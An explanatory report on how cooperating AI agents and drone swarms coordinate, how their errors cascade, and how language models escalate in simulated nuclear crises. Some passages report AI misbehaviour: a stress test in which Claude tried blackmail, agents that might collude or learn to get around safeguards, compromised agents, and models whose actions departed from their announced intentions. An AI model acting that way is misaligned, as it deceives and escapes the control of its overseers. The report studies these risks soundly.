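Auctions only work if someone can write down what each task is worth. Multi-agent reinforcement learning avoids that step. Designers choose a reward for the group, such as a point for every new patch of ground seen and a penalty for every collision, and the vehicles practise in simulation, often for millions of attempts. Each vehicle has a policy, a rule (normally a neural network) that turns what the vehicle observes into its next action. Training adjusts all the policies to raise the expected total reward,

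$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the group's reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The training is difficult for three reasons. A shared reward doesn't show which drone earned it. Each drone's surroundings keep changing because the others are learning too. The number of possible joint moves also grows exponentially with the number of drones, so ten drones with five possible moves each have 9,765,625 joint moves at every step. A common solution is to train the drones with a central program that has full information and scores their moves. The program is removed before the flight, and each drone then relies only on its own observations.

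Drones trained in this way may need very few messages, because they rely on shared habits instead of bids. If two of them approach the same gap, both might turn right because they did so throughout training. But a drone from another manufacturer may have learned to turn left, and the two habits together can cause a crash even though neither is wrong in itself. Researchers have seen the same effect in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, where software agents trained with copies of themselves played well together but much worse with people. Training with many different partners helps, as long as some of them resemble the partner the drone later meets.

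Unfamiliar conditions cause similar trouble. A policy trained with reliable radio may behave erratically when the radio fails, and one trained in light wind may choose poor actions in a gale. The network still produces an action, without indicating that it is a guess. Learned policies also usually lack a guarantee like the auction's minimum of one half, so the evidence for them comes from testing and covers only the conditions tested. When every drone carries a copy of the same policy, they all share its flaws, which is a form of common-cause error.

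### From a commander's sentence to numbers

Both methods need numerical inputs, but commanders give orders in words, a mismatch the Pentagon's orchestrator contest is meant to address. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who headed one of the offices behind the contest, asked in the Defense Innovation Unit's announcement for "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". In an allocation problem, the effects become the list of tasks, the priorities become values, the timing becomes deadlines or an order of work, and the constraints become limits on which assignments are allowed. A language model can convert the commander's words into structured data, which a conventional algorithm can then use to allocate the tasks.

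Suppose the commander says, "Search all three areas, C above all, and be careful around A." The model has to turn "above all" into a number. If it raises the values for C by 10%, vehicle 3's highest bid is still 6, for B. If it raises them by 25%, C is worth 6.25 to vehicle 3, which goes there instead. When every radio works, the group covers all three areas with either increase. If vehicle 1's bid is lost, the 10% increase leaves C, the commander's top priority, unsearched, and the 25% increase leaves B unsearched.

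"Be careful around A" is worse because it could mean a ban or a penalty. Suppose the model treats it as a penalty and subtracts 4 points from every vehicle's value for A. The best assignment still sends vehicle 2 there, for a total of 16 points. It keeps sending a vehicle to A until the penalty passes 8, because without A, one vehicle has nothing to do and the other two can earn only 12 points together. If the commander urged caution because nuclear missile launchers are hidden in A, the model still sends a drone over them, which the instruction was meant to prevent.

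Showing the result to the operator catches some of these mistakes. An officer looking at a map will notice a waypoint in the wrong place. A weight of 1.1 that should have been 1.25, or a ban that has become a penalty, is much harder to notice because the first plan on the screen may look the same with or without the mistake. Showing the operator what the drones would do after losing a vehicle or a link would help the commander correct the order before the difference mattered.

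### Many drones, and drones that coordinate

A group of drones is coordinating if, when one is removed in the middle of a mission, the others take over its work without an operator's help. News reports often call any large group of drones a swarm, even when the drones don't coordinate. A light show, for example, can use thousands of drones, each following a route that a computer fixed beforehand. The size of a group shows only how many drones an army can buy and launch, though that matters a great deal in war.

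On 8 January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, American troops flew four small drones at a column of inflatable tanks. One drone led and guided the other three, which exploded almost together. Officials called it the first armed drone swarm on American soil, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026). Auterion (2026), one of the companies involved, describes one operator commanding three autonomous strike drones against three targets. The drones shared a communication system, but when DefenseScoop asked whether the demonstration had used AI, an official did not specify. The public accounts also don't explain what the three followers would have done without their leader.

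The demonstration was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon programme to test and scale up new ways of fighting with AI. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asks for much more in the programme's later call for proposals. Each swarm must have at least four drones in the air at once, with decentralised control so that the loss of one system doesn't stop the rest. The Pentagon also wants AI agents that assign roles among the vehicles, and drones that can navigate and communicate under jamming. The drones should complete whole missions by themselves, including finding and attacking targets, with "minimal operator intervention" but under "meaningful human command". As reported, the call doesn't explain how a swarm would meet both conditions.

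The Pentagon wants the swarms to combine drones and control software from several vendors, but coordination learned with one set of partners tends to fail with another. It also wants "in-field learning", which would let the system change its confidence thresholds and target categories during a mission. A swarm that did so would differ from the one that testers had approved. Both problems can be solved. Vendors could agree on a common bidding protocol, for instance, and commanders could lock the thresholds before take-off. But the programme aims to have tested packages ready for operational units within 90 days, which leaves little time to find out how different vendors' drones behave together when something goes wrong.

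Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, reported that the Pentagon received 133 submissions and chose 25 companies for a second event, Crucible 2, scheduled for 22 to 26 June 2026 at Camp Blanding. Some of the 25 were to demonstrate their systems and others only to watch, so the number chosen is a better measure of the industry's interest than of working swarms.

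Reports of larger drone numbers often include less detail about coordination. The Air National Guard's *184th Wing Point Defense Battle Lab tests autonomous drone swarms* (2026) describes a demonstration in Kansas on 7 May 2026 in which companies showed how a single ground operator could coordinate up to 1,000 small drones. That ratio doesn't show whether the drones divided the work among themselves or one computer on the ground divided it for them. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports a plan to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a competition. Buying that many drones would not create a swarm if each one had its own pilot.

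In 2023 the Pentagon's Replicator initiative set out to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles by 2026 (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*). Yet the Swarm Forge call, issued in 2026, still says that the United States lacks "the inventory and the doctrine" to use coordinated low-cost robots in large numbers. In September 2026 the Air Force was also looking for quickly deployable swarms of AI-controlled drones to guard its bases (Peck, 2026, *US Air Force seeks ‘rapidly deployable’ drone swarms for base security*).

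Combat use seems to involve small groups of drones. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units were regularly using software from a local company, Swarmer, typically with three drones at a time. People chose the target, and the drones coordinated when each would strike. This fits the definition of a swarm better than many larger displays do. Israel reportedly used a swarm against Hamas in Gaza as early as 2021. Evidence about Chinese systems often consists of footage and exhibitions. For example, film of a 2020 test by a state-owned electronics institute shows drones leaving a truck with 48 launch tubes. The film is good evidence that the system can launch many drones quickly, but it shows almost nothing about what they can do together after launch.

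Drone wingmen, which the US Air Force calls collaborative combat aircraft, are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The two early designs are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. Shortly before the YFQ-44A's first flight, Anduril said it would fly the aircraft semi-autonomously from the start and so skip parts of the usual testing (Losey, 2025, *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy*). But flying one aircraft semi-autonomously doesn't show that several can divide tasks among themselves, and with a fighter pilot in charge they may not need to very often.

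On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon is to hold talks with Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, then send the President its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. Creating the command requires a law, but if Congress doesn't pass one, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

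Project Agincourt, the small team setting up the command that will give the orders, is also helping to shape the orchestrator software that will turn those orders into tasks. Its chief operating officer, Max Strasiser, is also the Pentagon's programme manager for unmanned systems, and he spoke for the orchestrator programme in the November announcement relayed by Newsroom America.

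## How errors arise and spread among cooperating agents

In the shore search, two drones flew to area A and none to area C because one bid never arrived. Both drones worked as designed and had the same goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of failure miscoordination. It distinguishes miscoordination from conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and from collusion, in which agents cooperate when people need them to compete. For example, pricing programs at rival petrol stations collude if they learn to keep prices high together.

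Under its strict definition, miscoordination occurs only between agents that prefer exactly the same outcomes. This is rare among people, since even teammates may each want to score the winning goal. Designers can give software agents identical goals, but an army's agents won't always have them. If a logistics agent is rewarded for saving fuel and a reconnaissance agent for covering ground, the two can work against each other while serving the same commander. By Hammond and colleagues' definitions, this is a mild form of conflict. Agents on the same team can also collude. If a critic agent learned to approve all of the planning agent's drafts, the two would be cooperating where their designers wanted them to oppose each other. Conflict between opposing forces' agents is a separate problem, which researchers study in simulated crises.

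Hammond and colleagues consider miscoordination the simplest of the three and expect it to fade as AI systems get better at communicating. If agents share a goal and can talk, one can announce what it will do and the others can adjust. They name two exceptions, which are decisions that must be made in a split second and situations where communication is impractical. Both apply to a swarm whose communications are being jammed.

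Better communication also doesn't fix every team failure. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that working together can make an agent's existing faults more or less common and can create faults that no member has alone. No well-documented public case shows a military team of AI agents failing in these ways, so the military examples here are invented.

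### Lost context and clashing assumptions

Suppose an image-reading agent reports that it saw no missile launchers in a valley, and adds that cloud covered most of the valley. A second agent shortens this to "no launchers seen in the valley". A third, which plans routes, treats the valley as safe. The second agent's summary is true, but it omits the cloud cover that could have hidden launchers.

Errors can also arise when a message arrives complete but the receiver misreads it because the two agents make different assumptions. Suppose a planning agent writes that drones will cross a friendly air-defence zone at 06:00, meaning local time. The air-defence agent assumes universal time, which is three hours behind local time in the strait, so it opens the safe corridor three hours late. The drones arrive while the corridor is still closed, and their own side may mistake them for enemy drones.

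Hammond and colleagues ran a small test of this kind of clash. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. They put the two on the same simulated road. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). GPT-3.5 is a very old model and the researchers set up the clash on purpose, so the result can't be used to predict how current systems would behave. Still, like the Overcooked agents, each driver would have passed a test with a copy of itself.

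*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known catalogue of failures in agent teams. Human experts read more than 150 transcripts of teams working mostly on programming and mathematics, and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. They then had a language model label the remaining transcripts in a set of just over 200.

| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
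|---|---|---|
| Design and instructions | 41.8% | Repeating finished steps (17.1%), departing from the task (11.0%), not recognising when to stop (9.8%) |
| Agents out of step | 36.9% | Acting against their own reasoning (14.0%), assuming instead of asking (11.7%), drifting off the task (7.2%) |
| Checking | 21.3% | Stopping too early (7.8%), checking too little (6.8%), checking wrongly (6.7%) |

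One transcript shows both lost context and a bad assumption. A supervisor agent trying to log in to a phone application gave a second agent an email address as the username. The second agent had instructions stating that the username was the phone number, but it reported only that the login had failed. The supervisor didn't ask why, so the pair tried again and failed again.

In these teams, agents' assuming something instead of asking accounted for 11.7% of the failures, compared with 3.3% for lost conversation history and 1.7% for withheld information. This matters for military designs because a message format that requires agents to pass on every fact won't make the receiver ask about an ambiguous one.

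The catalogue has two weaknesses. The experts barely agreed in their first round of labelling (0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and reached 0.92 and 0.84 only after rewriting the definitions, so another group might have defined the categories differently. The teams also ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, so the failure rates recorded for six of the teams, between 41% and 87% of tasks, are out of date. The categories have lasted better, and the collection has since grown to 1,642 transcripts, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). But much of the later literature relies on this one collection, so papers that repeat its findings don't independently confirm them.

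### Small error rates in a long chain

Some simple arithmetic shows why long chains are risky. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose five agents work one after another on the convoy plan and each does its step correctly 98% of the time. The chance that all five steps are correct is

$$0.98^5 \approx 0.904$$

so about one plan in ten contains a mistake, although each agent errs only once in fifty. With twenty steps, one plan in three contains a mistake.

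This assumes that the errors are unrelated and that nobody catches them. If an orchestrator caught three out of four errors, each step would let a mistake through only 0.5% of the time, and all five steps would succeed 97.5% of the time. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) makes this argument more formally for a central checker, also assuming unrelated errors and a constant detection rate. But an orchestrator that misread the commander's order in the same way as its specialists would not catch the resulting errors.

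Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested how much a central checker helps. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team across six sets of tasks and nine models, for a total of 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computation. The table omits the fourth kind of team, a hybrid of the two kinds in the last two columns.

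| | One agent | Separate agents, results joined | Agents that debate | Agents under an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% |
| Missing context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Contradictions | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Coordination failures | none | none | 3.2% | 1.8% |

The orchestrator cut missing context by half or more and also reduced contradictions. But the team under it completed no more tasks than a single agent, partly because messages used computation that a single agent could spend on the problem. The hybrid team, whose members reported to an orchestrator and also wrote to one another, had a coordination failure rate of 12.4%.

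Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the task. On financial analysis, an orchestrated team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, since one agent could read company filings while others read the news or studied operations. On a planning task in Minecraft, all four kinds of team did worse than a single agent, and the worst scored 17.0% compared with the single agent's 56.8%. Each step there depends on the one before, so splitting the job only added messages. Staff work includes both kinds of task. Reading ten annexes at once resembles the financial analysis, while working out a route, then the fuel for it, then the timing is more like the Minecraft planning. A headquarters might therefore do better with a team that reads and a single agent that plans, though nobody seems to have tested that on military material.

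Kim and colleagues found that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times and orchestrated ones 4.4 times, and *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* repeats both figures. These figures come from an analysis of the transcripts and measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how often the team is wrong. In finished tasks, separate agents failed 63% of the time and a lone agent 53%, which is a real but ordinary loss.

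The strongest models in that study, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best, but newer models still have the difficulty. *Worse Together* (2026), which used Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, describes how performance breaks down in teams that serve several users at once. A headquarters has many users, and their requests will sometimes conflict.

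### Agreement that proves little

The obvious answer to unreliable agents is to ask several of them. Suppose three agents must each decide whether a column of trucks carries conventional missiles only, and each gets such questions wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

That is 2.8%, a big improvement on 10%. Now suppose that in half of all cases the three rely on a shared source, such as one database of vehicle types, and are right or wrong together. In those cases they are worth a single agent. The majority is then wrong

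$$0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.028 = 0.064$$

or 6.4% of the time, more than twice as often. These figures are illustrative too, but the effect is general. Engineers call a mistake that several parts make for the same reason a common-cause error.

The shared source also makes wrong answers harder to detect. If the agents' errors were independent, one of the three would dissent in 27 of every 28 wrong majorities, so an officer who investigated every split vote would catch nearly all of them. With the shared source, about four in five wrong majorities are unanimous, which gives the officer no dissent to investigate and a false reason for confidence. If the database lists a nuclear launcher as a conventional one, all three agents will clear the column for attack.

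Agents can also reach false agreement by talking. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which teams had to estimate probabilities for market questions. In one, a minority of the agents had the right answer but gave it up after the others criticised it. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the third, the agents converged on a midpoint between their views. These mechanisms are familiar from human committees, but three cases can't show how common they are among agents.

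Averaging the agents' estimates would be especially unhelpful to a commander. If one agent puts the chance that the trucks carry nuclear missiles at 10% and another at 70%, a joint estimate of 40% hides the most important fact, that they disagree. One may have information that the other lacks.

### Cascades and the crash of 2010

In a cascade, one agent's error or reaction triggers further errors or reactions in others. For example, a sensor agent might mistake a fishing boat for a missile boat. The agent that assigns drones then sends four to watch it. A third agent rates threats partly by how many sensors are following a contact, which is usually a fair sign of importance, so it raises the boat's rating. The higher rating draws more drones, which raises the rating again, while nobody watches the real missile boat. Only the sensor agent has made a mistake, though all three agents have followed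 sensible rules.

The standard precedent is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes. US regulators later traced much of the fall to a feedback loop. A fund's automated program was selling futures contracts at a pace tied to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. That raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

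Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva use this flash crash as a warning in a 2025 essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They describe a 15-minute crash that cost about $1 trillion. That figure overstates the damage because it is the loss of market value at the lowest point, and prices regained most of it the same afternoon, after an automatic five-second pause on the Chicago futures exchange broke the loop.

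Visible prices, a mechanism for halting trading, and mostly reversible losses helped the market recover from the crash. A military cascade may lack all three. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, found that faulty runs often finish without an error signal, so a staff may see only a tidy plan. A commander can recall the drones surrounding the fishing boat but cannot undo a missile strike on it. The danger is greatest where a cascade could contribute to a false warning of attack.

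The trading programs were also mostly rivals, so the crash was not miscoordination in the strict sense. It is still a precedent for cooperating agents because the loop required only that the programs react to one another faster than people could step in.

### Group behaviour that nobody planned

A group of agents can cause an error even when no single agent makes a mistake. For example, twelve surveillance agents might each control one drone and share a log of when any drone last saw each place. Each agent sends its drone to the place that has gone longest without a visit. No drone has visited one naval base because planners didn't want drones near its missile submarines, but nobody marked the base as forbidden in the software. All twelve agents therefore send their drones there, which may look to the submarines' owner like the start of an attack.

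Emergence is behaviour that a group shows but its members don't show by themselves. SIPRI's essay gives the ant colony as an example and raises the concern that groups of agents might learn to get around safeguards. It cites a stress test in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail company officials, but that test involved one model acting alone, so it is weak evidence about groups. The essay also mentions a more relevant experiment, in which populations of language models developed shared conventions without central direction.

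In tests of 2026 models, some agents coordinated without being told to, though how often they did so varied widely between models. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) repeats and extends an earlier experiment in which agents had a shared memory but no instruction to coordinate through it. In the original runs, GPT-6 Astra coordinated in 50 of 50 simulated worlds, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 40 of 40, Claude Sonnet 5 in 2 of 50, and Gemini 3.7 Flash in none of 100. The repeat found the same split between the two Claude models, with Haiku coordinating in 50 of 50 worlds and Sonnet in 4 of 50, though the two had different reasoning-effort settings in the original runs. A related study, *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026), gave 13 models a message board and told them only that it existed, and the agents chose to use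 it.

Coordination helped in the shared-memory experiment, since the agents never succeeded jointly without it. But an armed force can't tell from a model's general ability whether a group of agents will coordinate this way. If testers approve a planning team that runs on one model, and a routine update replaces that model with a newer one, the agents may start or stop using the shared log to coordinate, even though no instruction has changed.

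Agents can sometimes resolve conflicts without communicating. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) examined 8,511 clashes across seven models, in which agents picked the same goal and each had to decide separately which of them should keep it. With five of the models, the agents agreed at the first attempt in more than 90% of clashes. Letting the models decide, instead of using a fixed rule that favoured the agent with the lowest number, reduced failed trials from 37 to 9. This is encouraging for drones that lose their radio link. But the two Llama models still did worse than a simple program with no language model, and one model that agreed 96% of the time also created more than twice as many clashes as some of the others, which suggests that agents good at resolving clashes may still be bad at avoiding them.

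### False data and compromised agents

Everything so far assumes that the agents are honest and that nobody is interfering. An opponent in war will try to interfere, and can do so at more points in a team of agents than in a single agent.

False data can enter through any agent that reads outside material, such as intercepted messages, pictures or public web pages. The agent turns this material into a neat report, which the next agent receives as a partner's report rather than a doubtful item from an open source. After two or three such steps, the claim may appear in a briefing with no trace of where it came from. Context is lost here as in the earlier cases, but someone has planted the false data to exploit that loss.

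A compromised agent is one that an opponent partly controls or has misled about its task. It sends its messages through the proper channels in the proper format, so its partners have little reason to doubt them. The drone auction depends on this trust even without an enemy. If vehicle 3 has an undetected camera fault, it still bids 6 for area B, wins, and flies there. The other two treat B as covered, and the bidding gives them no way to detect the error.

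Hammond and colleagues explain that agents can avoid miscoordination by safely following a leader's announcement, because a leader that shares their goal has no reason to lie. This fails if the leader is compromised, and the more faithfully the others follow, the more harm the leader does. Compromising an orchestrator therefore does more damage than compromising any other agent. A debating group has no such single point of failure, though one agent that keeps arguing for a false claim may still persuade a correct minority to abandon its position.

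SIPRI's essay lists several things an opponent might want, including sensitive information, the spread of malicious software from agent to agent, disinformation and sabotage. It adds that links between agents make the effects of a cyberattack harder to predict. Calculations like the one for the three checkers assume random errors at a fixed rate, such as 10%. They don't cover deliberate interference, because an opponent can choose the moment and the claim that will do the most damage.

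### Do redundancy, different models and checkers solve the problem?

Engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts, and some think agent teams need the same approach. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), named after a manufacturing standard that allows only a few defects per million, proposes leaving the individual agents unchanged and using redundancy and consensus to achieve reliability.

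Majority voting works very well when errors are independent. With eleven checkers instead of three, each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000. But if half of each checker's errors come from a shared source that misleads all of them at once, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, and a thousand checkers would do no better. Redundancy therefore protects well against a crashed drone or a random slip, but poorly against a wrong map that every agent uses. The value of voting depends on how independent the errors are, which is hard to know before something goes wrong.

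The experiments don't establish how well voting works with real agents. In the separate-agent teams that Kim and colleagues tested, the results were joined together without a vote, so their poor performance isn't evidence against redundancy. However, the number of reasoning turns in the same study grew faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues conclude that with a fixed amount of computing power, each agent's share becomes too small beyond three or four agents. An armed force could buy more computing power, but it would not always have time for the extra turns.

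Using different models should make errors less alike. *MAESTRO* gives this some support, as it found that different models fail in characteristically different ways. The direct evidence is limited and discouraging. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on a web-research task. Mixed teams under an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated gained 2 points, largely because of their stronger member. The experiment measured overall success, not whether the models made the same mistakes, so diversity could still reduce common-cause errors while lowering performance somewhat, which might be a good trade for a question about nuclear missiles.

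Using different models doesn't help if they all read the same wrong report. Missile warning systems reduce that weakness by pairing infrared satellites with radars. The equivalent for the truck column would be to add a second kind of evidence, such as a radar image or a report from a person on the ground, before adding a second kind of language model. Collecting that evidence is slower and more expensive than adding a model, and a team of agents can't produce it through more reasoning.

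Checking agents have the best record of the three remedies. Cemri and colleagues worked with a team of programming agents that checked only its code. When they added a check against the overall aim, the team's success rate rose by 15.6 points. Before that, the team's checker had approved a chess program that allowed illegal moves, because it checked whether the code compiled and had comments, but not whether the program followed the rules of chess. A military checker could fail in the same way if it confirmed that a plan had every required section and that the fuel figures added up, without checking what the targets were.

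Checkers also make mistakes. In the *MAESTRO* tests, several language models judged the same failed runs and sometimes disagreed about what had gone wrong. A person who receives conflicting diagnoses must work out which one to believe. Operators' corrections can also fail for reasons unrelated to the agents.

Even a perfect check of each agent on its own would miss some failures. *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that accidents can arise from how controllers interact even when each works as designed. In the naval base case, a checker could inspect all twelve agents one by one and find that each had correctly chosen the most neglected place on the map. Only a test of the whole group, with the base on the map, would have shown the drones converging on it.

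Such tests rarely include agents from different companies. According to SIPRI's essay, AI laboratories mostly evaluate their own agents, and no framework required or enabled them to test how one company's agents behave with another's. The Cooperative AI Foundation paid for that essay and also published the report by Hammond and colleagues, so the two sources are not fully independent on how urgent the problem is. They are probably right, though, because a vendor that tests only its own products can't find out how those products will behave in the mixed swarms that the Pentagon wants.

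## How opposing AI agents behave in simulated crises

Agents on one team can fail even though they share a goal. When two armed forces both use agents, each side's agents also react to an opponent, and a crisis can escalate even if neither side wants it to. No public record exists of opposing AI agents facing each other in a crisis between nuclear powers, so the evidence comes from simple theory and from simulations in which language models play national leaders.

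### Two cautious systems and a delay

Suppose Red and Blue both patrol a strait with drones. Each has told its agents to match the other side's patrol. Neither can count the other's drones perfectly, so each side's agents assume that they have missed some and launch 20% more than they counted. That is a reasonable precaution. But if Red flies 10 drones, Blue flies 12, Red then flies about 14 and Blue about 17. After $n$ moves, the size of the latest patrol is

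$$x_n = x_0\,k^n$$

where $x_0$ is the starting number and $k$ is how strongly each side answers the other, here 1.2. Thirteen moves make the patrol more than ten times as large. If $k$ were 1, it would stay the same size, and below 1 it would shrink.

This is a simple case of inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side's deliberate act has an unintended meaning or effect for the other. Blue counts Red's extra drones as a threat, although Red launches them as insurance.

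Now add human review. If the agents take $m$ minutes to prepare each move and an officer takes another $d$ minutes to approve it, then after $t$ minutes the patrol has grown to roughly

$$x(t) = x_0\,k^{\,t/(m+d)}$$

The thirteen moves take two hours and ten minutes if each needs ten minutes of preparation and no review. Adding a 50-minute review of every move extends this to 13 hours, which gives leaders useful time to telephone each other. But the delay doesn't change $k$, so an officer who approves every proposal because each one looks reasonable slows the escalation without stopping it.

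Review can stop the escalation only if it weakens the responses, and one careful side may not be enough. Suppose Red still sends 120% as many patrols as Blue, while Blue's officers cut their response to 90% of Red's. The number of patrols then grows by a factor of 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 with each exchange. To stop the growth, Blue would have to stay below 83% of Red's number, and few commanders would accept that for long in a crisis.

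Delay can also do harm. Suppose a Blue officer is reviewing a proposal to send a larger patrol, based on the number of drones Red had out at 11:30. At noon, with the review still under way, Red calls half its drones home. Blue's larger patrol then takes off just after Red has backed down, and it looks to Red as if restraint made things worse. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. An officer with too much to read is more likely to act on outdated information.

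Real governments can talk to each other, and talking seems to help language models avoid war too. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports on 320 games played by four models. In the basic version, 65% of games ended in war. That share fell to 42.5% when the agents could communicate and rose to 81.3% when more countries took part.

### The 2024 experiment

Most of the later debate goes back to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The study simulated eight invented countries over 14 days, each choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. In each run, one language model played all eight countries and another described the consequences. All five models tested showed some escalation, even when the game began with no attack, and none later de-escalated by a statistically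 significant amount.

The four models with safety training rarely or never used nuclear weapons (at most about 0.2% of their actions). GPT-4-Base, which lacked that training, used them in about 7% of its actions. All five models are now obsolete. The simulation also assumed that actions happen without delay, so it can't show how human review would affect the results.

### Payne's tournament

In February 2026 Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published a much more detailed experiment in *AI Arms and Influence*. He set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two invented nuclear powers. One power had the better nuclear forces and the other the larger army, loosely as in the early Cold War. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

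On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions came from a ladder of 30 steps, and the models saw a description of each step but not its score.

| Score | Steps | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | 8 | Complete surrender down to a symbolic concession |
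| 0 | 1 | All forces return to their starting positions |
| 3 to 100 | 11 | Diplomatic protest up to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | 4 | Nuclear signalling: warnings, deployments, a test, a threat |
| 450 to 725 | 3 | Nuclear strikes, from a single tactical strike to several |
| 850 and 950 | 2 | Threats to destroy cities, then a final warning |
| 1000 | 1 | Full strategic war, with attacks on the capital and population centres |

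Territory decided who won, and a side that took a five-point lead won immediately. Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, at which point whichever side was ahead would win, but in half of them one side won outright well before the deadline.

The models behaved very differently. The wins in this table exclude games a model played against itself, and the percentages are shares of each model's games.

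| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Reached 125 or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Reached 450 or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached 850 or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached 1000 | 0% | 7% (by choice) | 14% (by accident) |

Claude usually did what it announced at low levels of escalation, which built trust, but often went further than announced once the crisis turned nuclear. It threatened cities in most of its games but never chose full strategic war. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, and it was the only model to choose full strategic war, on the fourth turn of one game. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost when it had no deadline, but with a deadline, the median of its highest escalation step per game rose from 175 to 900.

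No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes (actions at 125 or above) that they had a chance to answer.

#### The 95% figure

Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of the games, and at least one side did in all of them. Signalling can be as little as announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration", so the 95% figure is not the rate of nuclear attacks.

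King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the 95% figure in two conflicting ways. The title correctly applies it to nuclear signalling, and the text adds that crossing the threshold of tactical use was less common, but the page also quotes Payne as saying that 95% of games saw tactical nuclear use. Both statements also appear in the paper. The figure for tactical use seems to count every game in which at least one side reached 450 or above, which includes the two threats at 850 and 950, neither of which requires firing a weapon. Nuclear use was clearly common in these games, but 95% is an upper limit on its frequency.

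#### Accidents

Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose a step at 125 or above, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a step one to three places higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the change was accidental. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games.

GPT-5.2 reached full strategic war in two games, both times because a jump it had not chosen moved its action up the escalation scale. In one game it had chosen 950, the final warning, which is one step below the top. In the other it had chosen 725, a set of tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the largest possible jump took it to an attack on cities. Some footnotes in the paper say that GPT-5.2 chose full war, but the main text is explicit that it didn't.

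These two games show that GPT-5.2's choices left little margin for error, but they are not evidence that it would choose to destroy a country. Payne's accident rates are part of the game's design, not estimates for real forces. Even so, a side that stops one step short of catastrophe can avoid it only if nothing goes wrong at that step.

The models also handled accidents badly. Their instructions suggested they consider telling the opponent when a move was unintended, but none did so explicitly. Their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. In the drone model, an accident is a sudden jump in one side's patrol, and the other side responds as usual.

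#### Deadlines

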